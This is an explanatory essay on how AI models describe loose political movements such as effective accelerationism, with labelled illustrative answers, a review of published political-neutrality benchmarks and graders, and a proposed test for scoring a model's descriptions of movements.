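> The movement's official statement is Marc Andreessen's 2023 Techno-Optimist Manifesto. Accelerationists oppose all regulation of AI because they believe that intelligence is a product of thermodynamics. The movement is growing quickly, and its followers include many of the most powerful people in Silicon Valley. They show their commitment by adding "e/acc" to their online profiles.

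Nearly every line is based on something real, so the description would convince a reader who didn't know the subject. The second point takes one founder's post-humanism and presents it as indifference to extinction shared by the whole movement. The fourth also presents one person's view, Verdon's on open source, as everyone's. The last paragraph invents an official statement and a chain of reasoning. It also treats a profile tag as a commitment, although Asparouhova describes some well-known people adding it as "a sign of solidarity".

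*An over-hedged answer, written for illustration:*

> Effective accelerationism means different things to different people. It has no official membership or doctrine, so it is difficult to say with any certainty what its adherents believe, and their views may have changed over time. Some people who may identify with it appear to be broadly positive about certain kinds of technology. It is sometimes associated with ideas about artificial intelligence, markets or the future, but some people who use the term may not share any of them. Supporters argue that it has benefits, while critics have raised concerns.

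Nothing here is false. But if the assistant replaced "effective accelerationism" with "transhumanism", it would hardly have to change another word.

*A good answer, written for illustration:*

> Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a loose online movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance faster. In a founding text that year, the accounts Beff Jezos and bayeslord argued that competitive markets handle new technology better than central control does. I know of no reliable survey of supporters, but their writing shows that they disagree about whether to focus on AI or on building things of any kind. Jezos, whose real name is Guillaume Verdon, was speaking for only part of the movement when he wrote that intelligence must move beyond biology to reach the stars. Both accounts have supported work to align AI with human welfare. Critics say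 e/acc presents the tech industry's interests as philosophy and values technology above human dignity. In 2026 one writer called the movement mostly dead, though Verdon was still promoting it that July. Neo-Nazi "accelerationists" are a separate movement.

### The good answer, sentence by sentence

1. **"…began on Twitter in 2022."** The launch post is the evidence. The answer leaves out the audio conversations that led up to it.
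2. **"Its supporters want technology…"** This is the only claim about supporters in general. It is safe because it is close to what the name means, and someone who used the name without wanting faster progress would probably be joking.
3. **"In a founding text that year…"** The July 2022 notes support this directly. Calling them "a" founding text leaves room for the others. The thermodynamics is missing because it takes several sentences to explain and may matter little to most supporters.
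4. **"I know of no reliable survey…"** The word "reliable" allows for the Twitter poll. "No survey exists" would claim more than a search can show.
5. **"Some focus on AI…"** The Turing Church writer describes the focus on AI, and the "just build" post shows the broader attitude. The answer gives no proportions because nobody has measured them.
6. **"Jezos, whose real name is…"** The wording follows the notes, including their "parts of e/acc". It omits the term "post-humanist", which many readers would have to look up.
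7. **"Both accounts have also supported…"** Without this sentence, many readers would take the previous one to mean that the founders don't care what happens to people. The evidence is Asparouhova's account and the bayeslord post she quotes. Her sympathy for the movement is a reason to check for other posts that contradict it.
8. **"Critics say…"** This combines the charges in *Effective obfuscation* and the Techdirt article. Klein's objection would have been as good a choice. The answer leaves out insults such as Timnit Gebru's "absolutely bonkers", which tell the reader only that she disapproves.
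9. **"In 2026 one writer…"** "One writer" shows how thin the evidence of decline is, and the July interview is the reason for the second half.
10. **"Neo-Nazi 'accelerationists'…"** Six words prevent a serious mistake about people who have nothing to do with neo-Nazis.

Andreessen is the most debatable omission. He is more famous than anyone in the answer, and a reader who found e/acc through his manifesto would want to know the connection. But a sentence about him would have to explain that the manifesto is his own, and something else would have to be cut to make room. The answer also omits open source because only Verdon's view on it is documented. In practice, the answer would also link to the notes and the other sources.

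### Different people asking

If someone asks for one line, the shared aim comes first and the founders' argument second. *Written for illustration:*

> E/acc is a loose online movement whose supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance faster, and whose founders trust markets more than central control to guide it.

The model can cut the warning about neo-Nazis because the user asked about e/acc by name. If they had asked about "accelerationism", even a one-line answer would need to mention that the word has several meanings.

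Suppose someone asks, "Why do these e/acc lunatics want AI to kill us all?" The assistant should answer the worry without repeating the insult or telling the user off for it. *Written for illustration:*

> I haven't found e/acc's founders saying they want that, and both have supported work to align AI with human welfare. The worry comes from their 2022 notes, which say e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and from the view of one founder, Beff Jezos, that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. It's reasonable to ask what would happen to people in that future, and the notes don't give much of an answer.

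The assistant has kept only the facts about human survival from the longer answer, because those are what the user asked about.

An adherent might ask, "I've had e/acc in my bio since 2023. What do we believe?" The assistant can skip the definition, but it shouldn't write "we", flatter the user or remove the criticism. *Written for illustration:*

> People with e/acc in their bios don't all agree, so you may not recognise all of this. In their 2022 notes, Jezos and bayeslord argue that markets handle new technology better than central control. Jezos also thinks intelligence must move beyond biology, a view the notes attribute to only part of the movement. Critics say e/acc makes the tech industry's interests sound like philosophy. If I've got something wrong, I'd like to know which part.

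If the user replies that nobody in e/acc wants to move beyond biology, the assistant can accept that this user doesn't want to, and quote the line in which Jezos says he does. Because its developer sells AI, the assistant should also check that it isn't describing the movement too favorably.

### When the training data ends too early

A model whose training data ended in early 2024 would have learned about e/acc near its height. Asparouhova could reasonably write then that the movement "persists, and is growing". A model repeating those words in December 2026 would probably be wrong. It may not detect the error, partly because people keep writing about any month for years, so its data contains relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff.

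Some statements age much worse than others:

| Statement | What happens to it |
| --- | --- |
| "In 2022, Jezos and bayeslord argued that markets handle new technology better than central control." | Stays true, because it has a date |
| "Nobody knows who Beff Jezos is." | Became false in December 2023 |
| "E/acc is growing." | Plausible in early 2024, doubtful by 2026 |
| "The White House takes the side of AI safety advocates against e/acc." | Depends on who is president; by September 2026 the White House had joined attacks on those advocates, according to Johnston |

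A model without search should put its caveat on the statements that could have changed and leave the others alone. *Written for illustration:*

> Effective accelerationism is an online movement that began in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance faster. My information ends in early 2024, when the movement was gaining attention. I can't tell how popular it is now, or whether its best-known supporters have changed their minds.

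A model that can search should do so before describing the movement's size, politics or prominent figures. "E/acc" together with Verdon's name is a better query than "accelerationism", which could return results about the neo-Nazi clubs. The model should also check the newest result against others. A model that found only *The slow death of the accelerationist* would report that the movement was over. It would miss that view entirely if it found only the interview with Hsu.

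## What existing tests of political neutrality measure

A developer who wants a model to give the good answer about effective accelerationism, not the confident list, needs a way to score answers. The closest published tests measure political neutrality, but researchers wrote them for policy disputes, party politics and conflicts between countries. Trying one false sentence on all of them can help show how well each would work for movements: "Most people who use the name Slowpath want the government to license apps." The sentence is calm and insults nobody, but only 46% of those people want licensing.

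### Matching requests from opposing sides

Anthropic's paired-prompts test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. It has 1,350 pairs, which cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, questions about research and funny stories. A second model, the grader, reads both answers and checks three things:

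- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declined to help.

The main score is roughly the percentage of pairs that the grader rates as even-handed. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, so small gaps between companies mean little. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers. A higher rate isn't always better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side in it.

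Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. On 1,350 pairs, that is about 23 failures, down from about 69. The improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to convince the user of something. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

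Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 99% for even-handedness in October, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, couldn't find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that score, so it wrote its own test of 36 pairs. A grader from outside Anthropic passed the two Claude models tested on 34 to 36 of the pairs. These results are consistent with the 99% score but can't confirm it, because a model that passes all 36 pairs could still fail up to about 8% of the time.

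Many of the test's tasks are requests to argue for something, which may not be what most people want from the model. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, policy or social issues, but users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. They more often wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. Asking what a movement believes is also a request for information.

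Paired prompts also need a comparable movement on the opposing side, and there may not be one. Pairing antifa with the Proud Boys compares a loose movement with an organisation that has had chapters and a chairman. An accurate model would describe them differently, and a grader looking for similar treatment might count that against it. Passing an inaccurate model is a worse error. If a model oversimplifies two rival movements to the same degree, its answers will match and the pair will pass. The false sentence about Slowpath would pass if the model made an equally confident claim about Slowpath's opponents.

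*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tests models with matched pairs of prompts about conflicts between countries. Each pair came from one of 61 templates in which one country violates international law against another, and the second prompt swapped only the countries' names. A grader scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15, adding up five kinds of difference such as loaded wording and who gets the blame. The study ran 800 pairs on each of seven open-weight models (models anyone can download).

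Abboud and colleagues also measured how much answers vary for no political reason, using pairs of fictional countries, pairs of real countries with no recent conflict, and prompts with only the opening sentence reworded. On the 0-to-3 scale for depth of argument, countries in conflict or tension averaged 1.18, the fictional and peaceful pairs averaged 1.00, and the reworded prompts scored 0.94. Most of the apparent bias in argument was therefore ordinary inconsistency. Even so, all seven models had higher total scores for countries in conflict or tension than for the other pairs, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

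Swapping names works here because the right answer stays the same. Replacing "effective accelerationists" with "AI pause campaigners" in "What do effective accelerationists believe?" changes the right answer, but the method could still show whether a model judges the same act differently depending on which movement's adherents did it.

### The same question in five tones

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, varies the politics of the person asking. It has about 500 prompts, with five for each of 100 topics: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in each direction. In the neutral prompt on the US border, the user asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged liberal version, the user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and in the charged conservative one, the user describes an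 invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it.

The grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks responses for five problems. User invalidation means dismissing the user's viewpoint, and user escalation means amplifying it. Personal political expression means presenting a political opinion as the model's own. Asymmetric coverage means emphasising one legitimate perspective and leaving out others when the user didn't ask for one side. The fifth problem is refusing a political question without a good reason. The grader combines its findings into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

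The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Zero may not be achievable, since even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to show good behaviour scored above it. Charged prompts caused most of the problems, and strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity the most.

OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of political responses.

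Varying the tone of the questions is useful for movements, because people do ask about "these e/acc lunatics". But inaccuracy isn't one of the five problems the test checks for, so the false sentence about Slowpath would probably get a perfect score. The check for asymmetric coverage comes closest to catching a flattened description, since leaving out a faction leaves out a perspective. The grader can only catch the omission if it has information about the faction, though, and it may lack that for a small movement. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, although search may supply most of the answer about a new or obscure movement.

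### Approval from both sides

Both of those tests use a model as the judge, whereas *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's ratings. It defines a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides while keeping the two sides' approval equal. Its dataset, PARETO, has ratings from 7,434 Americans on 20 issues.

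For each issue, the study used one survey question that captures the main disagreement, such as "Should abortion be legal?", to assign participants to a side. It took ten prompts per issue from Reddit, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. Five models answered each prompt in their default style. GPT 5.4 also wrote three more answers to each prompt, for 1,600 answers in total: one from each side's perspective, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs. Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model wrote it, and rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The study converted these ratings to a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with "agree" at 0.75.

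The definition has two parts. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval of an answer on each side. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P, if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, over all answers y in P

"Arg min" means the answer that makes the quantity smallest. Stray and colleagues call this answer the point of maximum equal approval. If the frontier is continuous and includes answers that each side prefers, it must cross the line where s₁ = s₂. It crosses only once, because along the frontier one side's approval rises only as the other's falls. A limited set of real answers may not include an exact tie, so the researchers choose the answer with the smallest gap.

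Suppose someone asks whether the government should license apps, and a model could give three answers:

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Argues for licensing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B. Gives each side's best case | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| C. Says the issue is complicated and stops | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

C has the smallest gap, but both groups prefer B to C, so C isn't on the frontier. A is on the frontier because no other answer pleases supporters as much. Of A and B, B has the smaller gap, so it is the neutral answer. Without the frontier, the formula would reward a model for answers that both groups dislike equally.

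The real results were encouraging for balanced answers. The last column shows how often each kind of answer reached maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
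| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Each side rated the balanced answer 0.06 lower than an answer that took its own side, a drop of about 8%. When participants rated whether the answer was fair, the drop was 2% or less. Approval fell more on some topics, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on police funding. The researchers attributed these larger drops to participants disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

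Four of the five models' default answers were more popular with liberals than with conservatives. Grok's average was nearly even, but it leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others, so an average near zero can come from leans that cancel out. Grok's default answer was on the frontier for only 5% of issues.

The finding that balanced answers have only a small disadvantage calls for some caution. Each participant saw only one answer per issue, so nobody chose between a balanced answer and one that agreed with them. GPT 5.4 also wrote all the balanced answers in a fixed, short format, so when they are compared with other models' default answers, it is hard to separate the effect of balance from the effects of length and layout.

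This definition suits the question "Should the government license apps?" much better than "What do Slowpath's adherents believe?" Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values. If answer B also contained the false sentence about Slowpath, most supporters and opponents of licensing wouldn't know it was false, so B would still be the neutral answer.

To use the method on a description of a movement, researchers would also need ratings from adherents. Like incel researchers, they would have to recruit from a population whose size nobody knows. Adherents may also not form a single side. If Slowpath's organisers and its critics each rated an answer 0.75 while its quiet adherents rated it 0.35, a test comparing only organisers with critics would show no gap and miss the quiet adherents' lower approval. The framework allows more than two groups, and Stray and colleagues mention the alternative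 of choosing the answer whose lowest approval from any group is highest. Someone would still have to identify the quiet adherents as a group first.

### Coverage and perceived slant

Stray and colleagues contrast their definition with two others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) proposed OvertonScore, the proportion of perspectives in the Overton window that an answer includes. The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. They tested the score with 1,208 participants. If the window contains five perspectives on app licensing, an answer that includes two of them scores 40%.

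Adding a perspective always improves this score. Stray and colleagues object that it may also reduce another group's approval and make the answer harder to read. For a movement, rewarding coverage is useful because it penalises descriptions that leave out a faction. But an answer that mentions every view gets full marks even if it makes a tiny minority look as large as the majority. Some movements also hold views that most people consider unacceptable, and an answer would earn no credit for reporting them if the score counted only perspectives inside the Overton window.

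Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had people read models' answers and label whether each favoured Democrats or Republicans. These ratings measure how the public perceives an answer, which matters to a company that wants both parties' supporters to trust its product. But in the licensing example, people might rate answer C as having no slant even though it gives the reader no information. The two labels also fit some movements badly. For example, a description could misreport effective accelerationists' views on human survival without seeming to help either party.

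### Sorting prompts before judging them

An answer that makes only one side's case is biased if the user asked a neutral question, but not if they asked for a persuasive essay. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, built a test around this point for Forum AI, a firm that evaluates AI models. They interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information, and turned the interviews into a flowchart. The first step is to sort the prompt into a type, and each type has its own standard:

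- For a factual question, the answer should be accurate and not imply doubt that the evidence doesn't support.
- For a directed prompt, where the user asks for one side's case, the model should provide it. Refusing counts as a failure.
- For a loaded question, the model should correct a false premise without overcorrecting.
- For a "should" question, it should present the views in a balanced way without steering the user.
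- For an open-ended question, it shouldn't use "nuance" to disguise a one-sided answer.

Each answer either passes or fails, and a second flowchart classifies failures as leaning left, leaning right or neither. Separate graders score the credibility of the cited sources and check each factual claim. The test has 3,135 prompts from online discussions, experts and models, and the researchers refresh about 500 of them every month. They ran it on four models as they stood in May 2026, with web search available.

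| Model | Passed on neutrality | No false claims | Source quality (0–100) | Lean of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 59% | 81.5 | 12.7 left for each right |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 75% | 78.8 | 4.9 left for each right |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 91% | 74.3 | 15.5 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70% | 57% | 73.7 | 4.2 right for each left |

Opus 4.7 failed this test nearly a fifth of the time, while Claude models released before and after it scored about 95% or more on Anthropic's paired-prompt test. Both results can be right, because a model can treat opposing requests alike and still use slanted wording when it answers an ordinary question.

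GPT-5.5 gave far more answers without false claims than Claude, although its sources were worse on average. Part of the difference comes from length, because a single error fails the whole answer and Claude's answers contained about 17 checkable claims each, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.5. But Claude also had a higher rate of false claims, 4.3% compared with 0.85%.

Sorting prompts first is a good idea for movements, and resembles the distinction between asking what adherents believe and asking whether they are right. The fact-checking standard would cause problems, because raters mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and otherwise mark it true. They would catch the false sentence about Slowpath, because a survey contradicts it. But no proper survey of effective accelerationists exists, so raters might well mark "most effective accelerationists want intelligence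 to leave biology behind" as true. They would pass more invented claims about shared beliefs when less is known about a movement.

The source scores could also penalise good evidence. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a companion paper (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), describes six types of source, from primary documents to informal sources, and counts informal sources among the problematic types. If the grader classed an adherent's blog post as informal, an assistant would lose marks for citing the best evidence of what that adherent thinks.

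### Rating whole articles

The other tests judge short answers, but people also read about movements in encyclopedias, which models may learn from and cite. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared articles on 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, which xAI's model Grok writes. Four models (Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. The instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does. To check that this didn't favour Wikipedia, the researchers removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

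The models rated Grokipedia's articles biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 30%. To see which politicians the bias favored, Vlahos and colleagues used experts' existing assessments of each politician's party. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and more negative about those from parties that support gay and transgender rights. Wikipedia's were slightly more favorable to politicians from parties that support gay and transgender rights or immigration. Party positions explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

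Judging a whole article makes sense because it can have faults that no single sentence shows, such as giving most of its space to scandals. But the Grokipedia articles averaged about 6,500 words, and a single score can't show where the bias is. An article on a movement might be too kind to its founders and too harsh on its ordinary adherents, and still score zero.

The scale also runs only from "against" to "in favour", so it doesn't measure flattening. An article could wrongly give every effective accelerationist the same five beliefs and still be polite about all of them. The second half of the method doesn't work for movements either. Researchers can look up a politician's party and find experts' ratings of it, but nobody has rated the positions of Slowpath's factions.

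### Models that grade models

All the tests described in detail here use models as graders, except PARETO and the ratings of perceived slant. Goldfarb and colleagues object that a company can't credibly grade its own product, and that two models may agree an answer is balanced when an expert would disagree with both. They have a stake in this argument because Forum AI offers independent evaluation. Forum AI, though independent, keeps its flowcharts and test prompts private, partly so that developers can't train models to pass, while Anthropic has published its prompts and the grader's instructions.

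Anthropic's evidence for its grader is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, and with Claude Opus 4.1 for 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. But chance could explain much of this agreement. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. On that assumption, 92% is a little over half the way from chance to perfect agreement, and 85% is about a sixth of the way. Models may also agree because they share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the grades are right.

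In Anthropic's appendix to the test, the GPT-5 and Claude graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer stated only that the issue was complex and people had different perspectives, while Claude failed the pair because that answer didn't engage with the request. Training a model against the more lenient grader might produce many over-hedged answers.

Other researchers report agreement using measures that correct for chance. One common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals what chance would produce.

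- On whether an answer was neutral, NewsBench's human experts reached an alpha of 0.72, above the 0.67 that Forum AI requires. Its model grader matched the experts' final verdicts fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines how many of a grader's verdicts were right with how many of the experts' verdicts it found, and 1 is perfect.)
- On whether factual claims were true, the same project's experts reached only 0.39. They often disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, for instance about whether the evidence justified "most states" in a claim about the UN Security Council.
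- The four models in the encyclopedia audit reached 0.40. Claude rated only 25% of articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral.

The second result is the most worrying for descriptions of movements, because the experts were divided over claims like "most adherents believe". A grader needs a definite rule for how much evidence is enough to support "most".

Expert guidance seems to help in building graders. Goldfarb and colleagues compared their own grader of source quality with two that AI coding agents built from a brief description of the task. On identifying bad sources, their grader scored 0.79 for agreement with experts, where 0 means chance, and the other two scored 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison favored their grader somewhat, because they had tuned it on experts' labels, while the coding agents never saw any and had only one round of revision. It also didn't cover neutrality.

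Model graders are more dependable for comparisons than for absolute scores. Abboud and colleagues had a second model, GLM-4.7, regrade all their pairs. It found more bias in every model's answers than Claude Opus 4.5 did, but the two graders ranked the models almost identically. Two people also graded 50 pairs without seeing the models' scores. On the randomly chosen half, Claude agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.69 compared with 0.81, corrected for chance agreement). In the encyclopedia audit, all four graders found Grokipedia more biased than Wikipedia, though they disagreed about how much bias there was.

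Models may also rate their own work more favourably. Abboud and colleagues avoided this by testing no models from the company that made their main grader. In the encyclopedia audit, Grok rated its own encyclopedia as more biased, which counts against simple favouritism, but its ratings differed the least of the four models'. NewsBench used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 to check facts, and found GPT-5.5 to be the most factual model. That result may well be right, but it would be more convincing with a fact-checker from another company.

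None of these studies tested whether a grader can correctly identify which people in a movement hold which views. A model that learned about a movement from its most frequent posters may accept a description that repeats their views, and a second grader that learned from the same posts will probably accept it too. Giving the grader a survey or a count of authors would let it check the description against evidence instead of against what it learned in training.

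## Testing a model's descriptions of movements

No published test seems to score how a model describes a diffuse movement. The test proposed here combines parts that researchers have tried separately on religions, political parties and policy disputes, but nobody has run the full test.

### The nearest relatives

Tests on religion show that a model's score can depend heavily on who writes the answer key. For The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, seven Christian scholars graded seven AI platforms on questions such as "What is the gospel?" A score of 65 or more meant that an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, which most churches accept. A score of 80 or more meant that it also reflected the Coalition's own founding documents and historic Protestant creeds. An accurate account of what Catholics believe could therefore lose marks, although about half of all Christians are Catholic.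 *JaleesBench* (2026) describes IslamTrust, which scores models against consensus Sunni principles and so could penalise an accurate account of Shia belief. If a developer asked only a movement's organisers to write the key, the test could likewise penalise an accurate account of what others in the movement believe.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tests only whether an answer mentions religion at all. This avoids taking sides within a faith, but it makes the test very easy to pass. In a presentation by CEFE-AI (2026), a group of universities that tests how models represent religions, a long answer about happiness scored 5 because it referred to Buddhism.

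A review by the Civil Rights Movement Archive (2026), a website founded by veterans of the American civil rights movement, comes closest to testing descriptions of a movement. It lists what several chatbots left out. For example, none mentioned the movement's criticism of national party leaders for failing to protect Black citizens from violence. Gemini and Grok also left out an alternative voter registration in which 80,000 Black Mississippians took part, while Claude and Perplexity included it. Such a list is a good start for the first of the five checks.

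### Coverage

Before seeing any answers, researchers list the positions that adherents are known to hold on the questions they argue about, leaving out any held by fewer than 5% of adherents. An answer covers a position if it states the position and makes clear that only some adherents hold it. The score is the number of positions covered divided by the number listed. This resembles OvertonScore, but the list is based on what adherents believe instead of what society finds acceptable.

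Graders should answer yes or no to whether a description covers each position, because models are poor at giving overall ratings. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, general-purpose models' ratings of summaries never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings. The descriptions should also be about the same length, since two sentences can't cover eight positions.

### Calibration

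Calibration compares how common an answer makes each view seem with how common a survey found it to be. Many answers contain no numbers, so researchers can show the answer to people who have never heard of the movement and ask what percentage of adherents they think hold each view. This also catches statements such as "they want a law", which readers tend to apply to nearly everyone. If eᵢ is the readers' average estimate for view i, sᵢ is the survey's figure, and there are n views, then

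calibration error = (|e₁ − s₁| + … + |eₙ − sₙ|) / n

Researchers should also report whether each estimate was too high or too low. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) did this for social networks that models had generated. Three of the models overestimated how much contact Democratic voters had with Democrats and underestimated how much Republican voters had. These errors could have cancelled out in an average over all voters.

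*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) shows that a calibration score needs to be compared with the score of a simple guess. Attia and Chudziak asked seven models how much eight parties in Japan and South Korea emphasised various issues, and checked the answers against researchers' coding of the parties' manifestos. When the models had to name which of four parties emphasised an issue most, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 22% for always naming the same party. But they placed a single party correctly on a four-level scale only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always answering "not a stated priority".

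The models placed 96% of parties correctly when the prompt included the right levels, which shows that they could use the scale but lacked the numbers. A model may likewise be able to identify a movement's largest faction but not estimate whether it makes up 35% of adherents or 80%, so researchers should test the two abilities separately. The result also suggests that giving an assistant the survey would help more than telling it to be careful. But the study measured how much space parties gave to issues, which is quite different from how many people hold a view.

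### Attribution

For this check, graders list every claim in the answer that needs a source, such as an opinion, a figure or an accusation. They then open each link and decide whether the page supports the claim as worded, including any quantity. For example, the sentence "supporters want a law" in an article doesn't support the claim "most supporters want a law". The score is the fraction of listed claims that are supported.

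Claims without links count toward the total, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by linking only its safest sentence. If the model has no search tool, researchers should leave this check out instead of scoring it zero.

### Recognition and the ideological Turing test

Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass an "ideological Turing test", which means describing a view so well that the people who hold it accept the description. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on Econlib (2011), after the economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested that he join a chat room with five liberals who had PhDs in social science. Liberal readers would question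 all six for an hour and vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian in the same way.

The law professor Ilya Somin soon tried a looser version of the ideological Turing test by writing liberal arguments on his blog, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he points out that his readers knew he was a libertarian, which made them wary.

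Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a larger and better controlled version in Britain. They recruited 600 people on opposite sides of Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism, and asked each for three reasons someone on their own side might give and three someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason written for the other side passed if a rater from that side agreed with it at least as much as that side agreed, on average, with its own members' reasons. These imitations passed 54% of the time on vaccines, about 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

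The comparison with genuine reasons matters because an absolute standard can understate how well people imitate. Brand and colleagues also used such a standard, under which an imitation passed if a rater chose "agree" or "strongly agree". Non-vegans imitating vegans passed 71% of the time, but vegans imitating non-vegans passed only 32% of the time. This was because non-vegans were lukewarm about reasons for eating meat, even when other non-vegans had written them, and not because the vegans were worse at imitation.

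The pass rates would probably have been lower if the researchers had not removed insults and put everything in the first person. For example, they changed "They are one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic" to "I think I will become magnetic". No one would edit a sneer out of a model's otherwise accurate description.

Passing shows that someone can express a view fluently, but reveals little about how many people hold it. For example, Slowpath's organisers might well accept "I want the government to license apps, because companies won't test them properly unless they have to" as one of their own, whether 5% or 95% of the movement agreed with them. Brand and colleagues note that commonly given reasons are more likely to pass, so a pass is some evidence that a reason isn't very rare, but it can't distinguish a view that half the movement holds from one that nearly everyone holds.

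Asking adherents how common a view is wouldn't be a reliable test of a model's description. According to the instructions for the AI discussion partner in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people tend to overestimate how much they agree with others in their own party. An organiser who wants licensing may therefore accept the claim that "most adherents want licensing" even if it is false.

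For the recognition check, researchers recruit judges from each faction, along with critics who know the movement well. Each judge sees only the part of the answer about their own group's views and reasons, mixed in with descriptions that members of that group wrote. Each group's score is the share of its judges who accept the model's description as accurate. Researchers report it next to the share who accept the members' descriptions. The lowest score matters most, because an average can hide an inaccurate description of a small faction.

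Judges should also mark any sentence they think is false. More rating scales would add little, because Stray and colleagues found that people's ratings of approval, bias, fairness and other qualities all rose and fell together.

### Stability

A model's description of a movement should not change much when the facts are the same. To test this, researchers ask the same question in several wordings and from users who mention different politics, then measure how far readers' estimates of each view shift. They also repeat one version exactly, because a model's answers vary even when the question is identical. The score is the average shift between versions minus the average shift between repeats.

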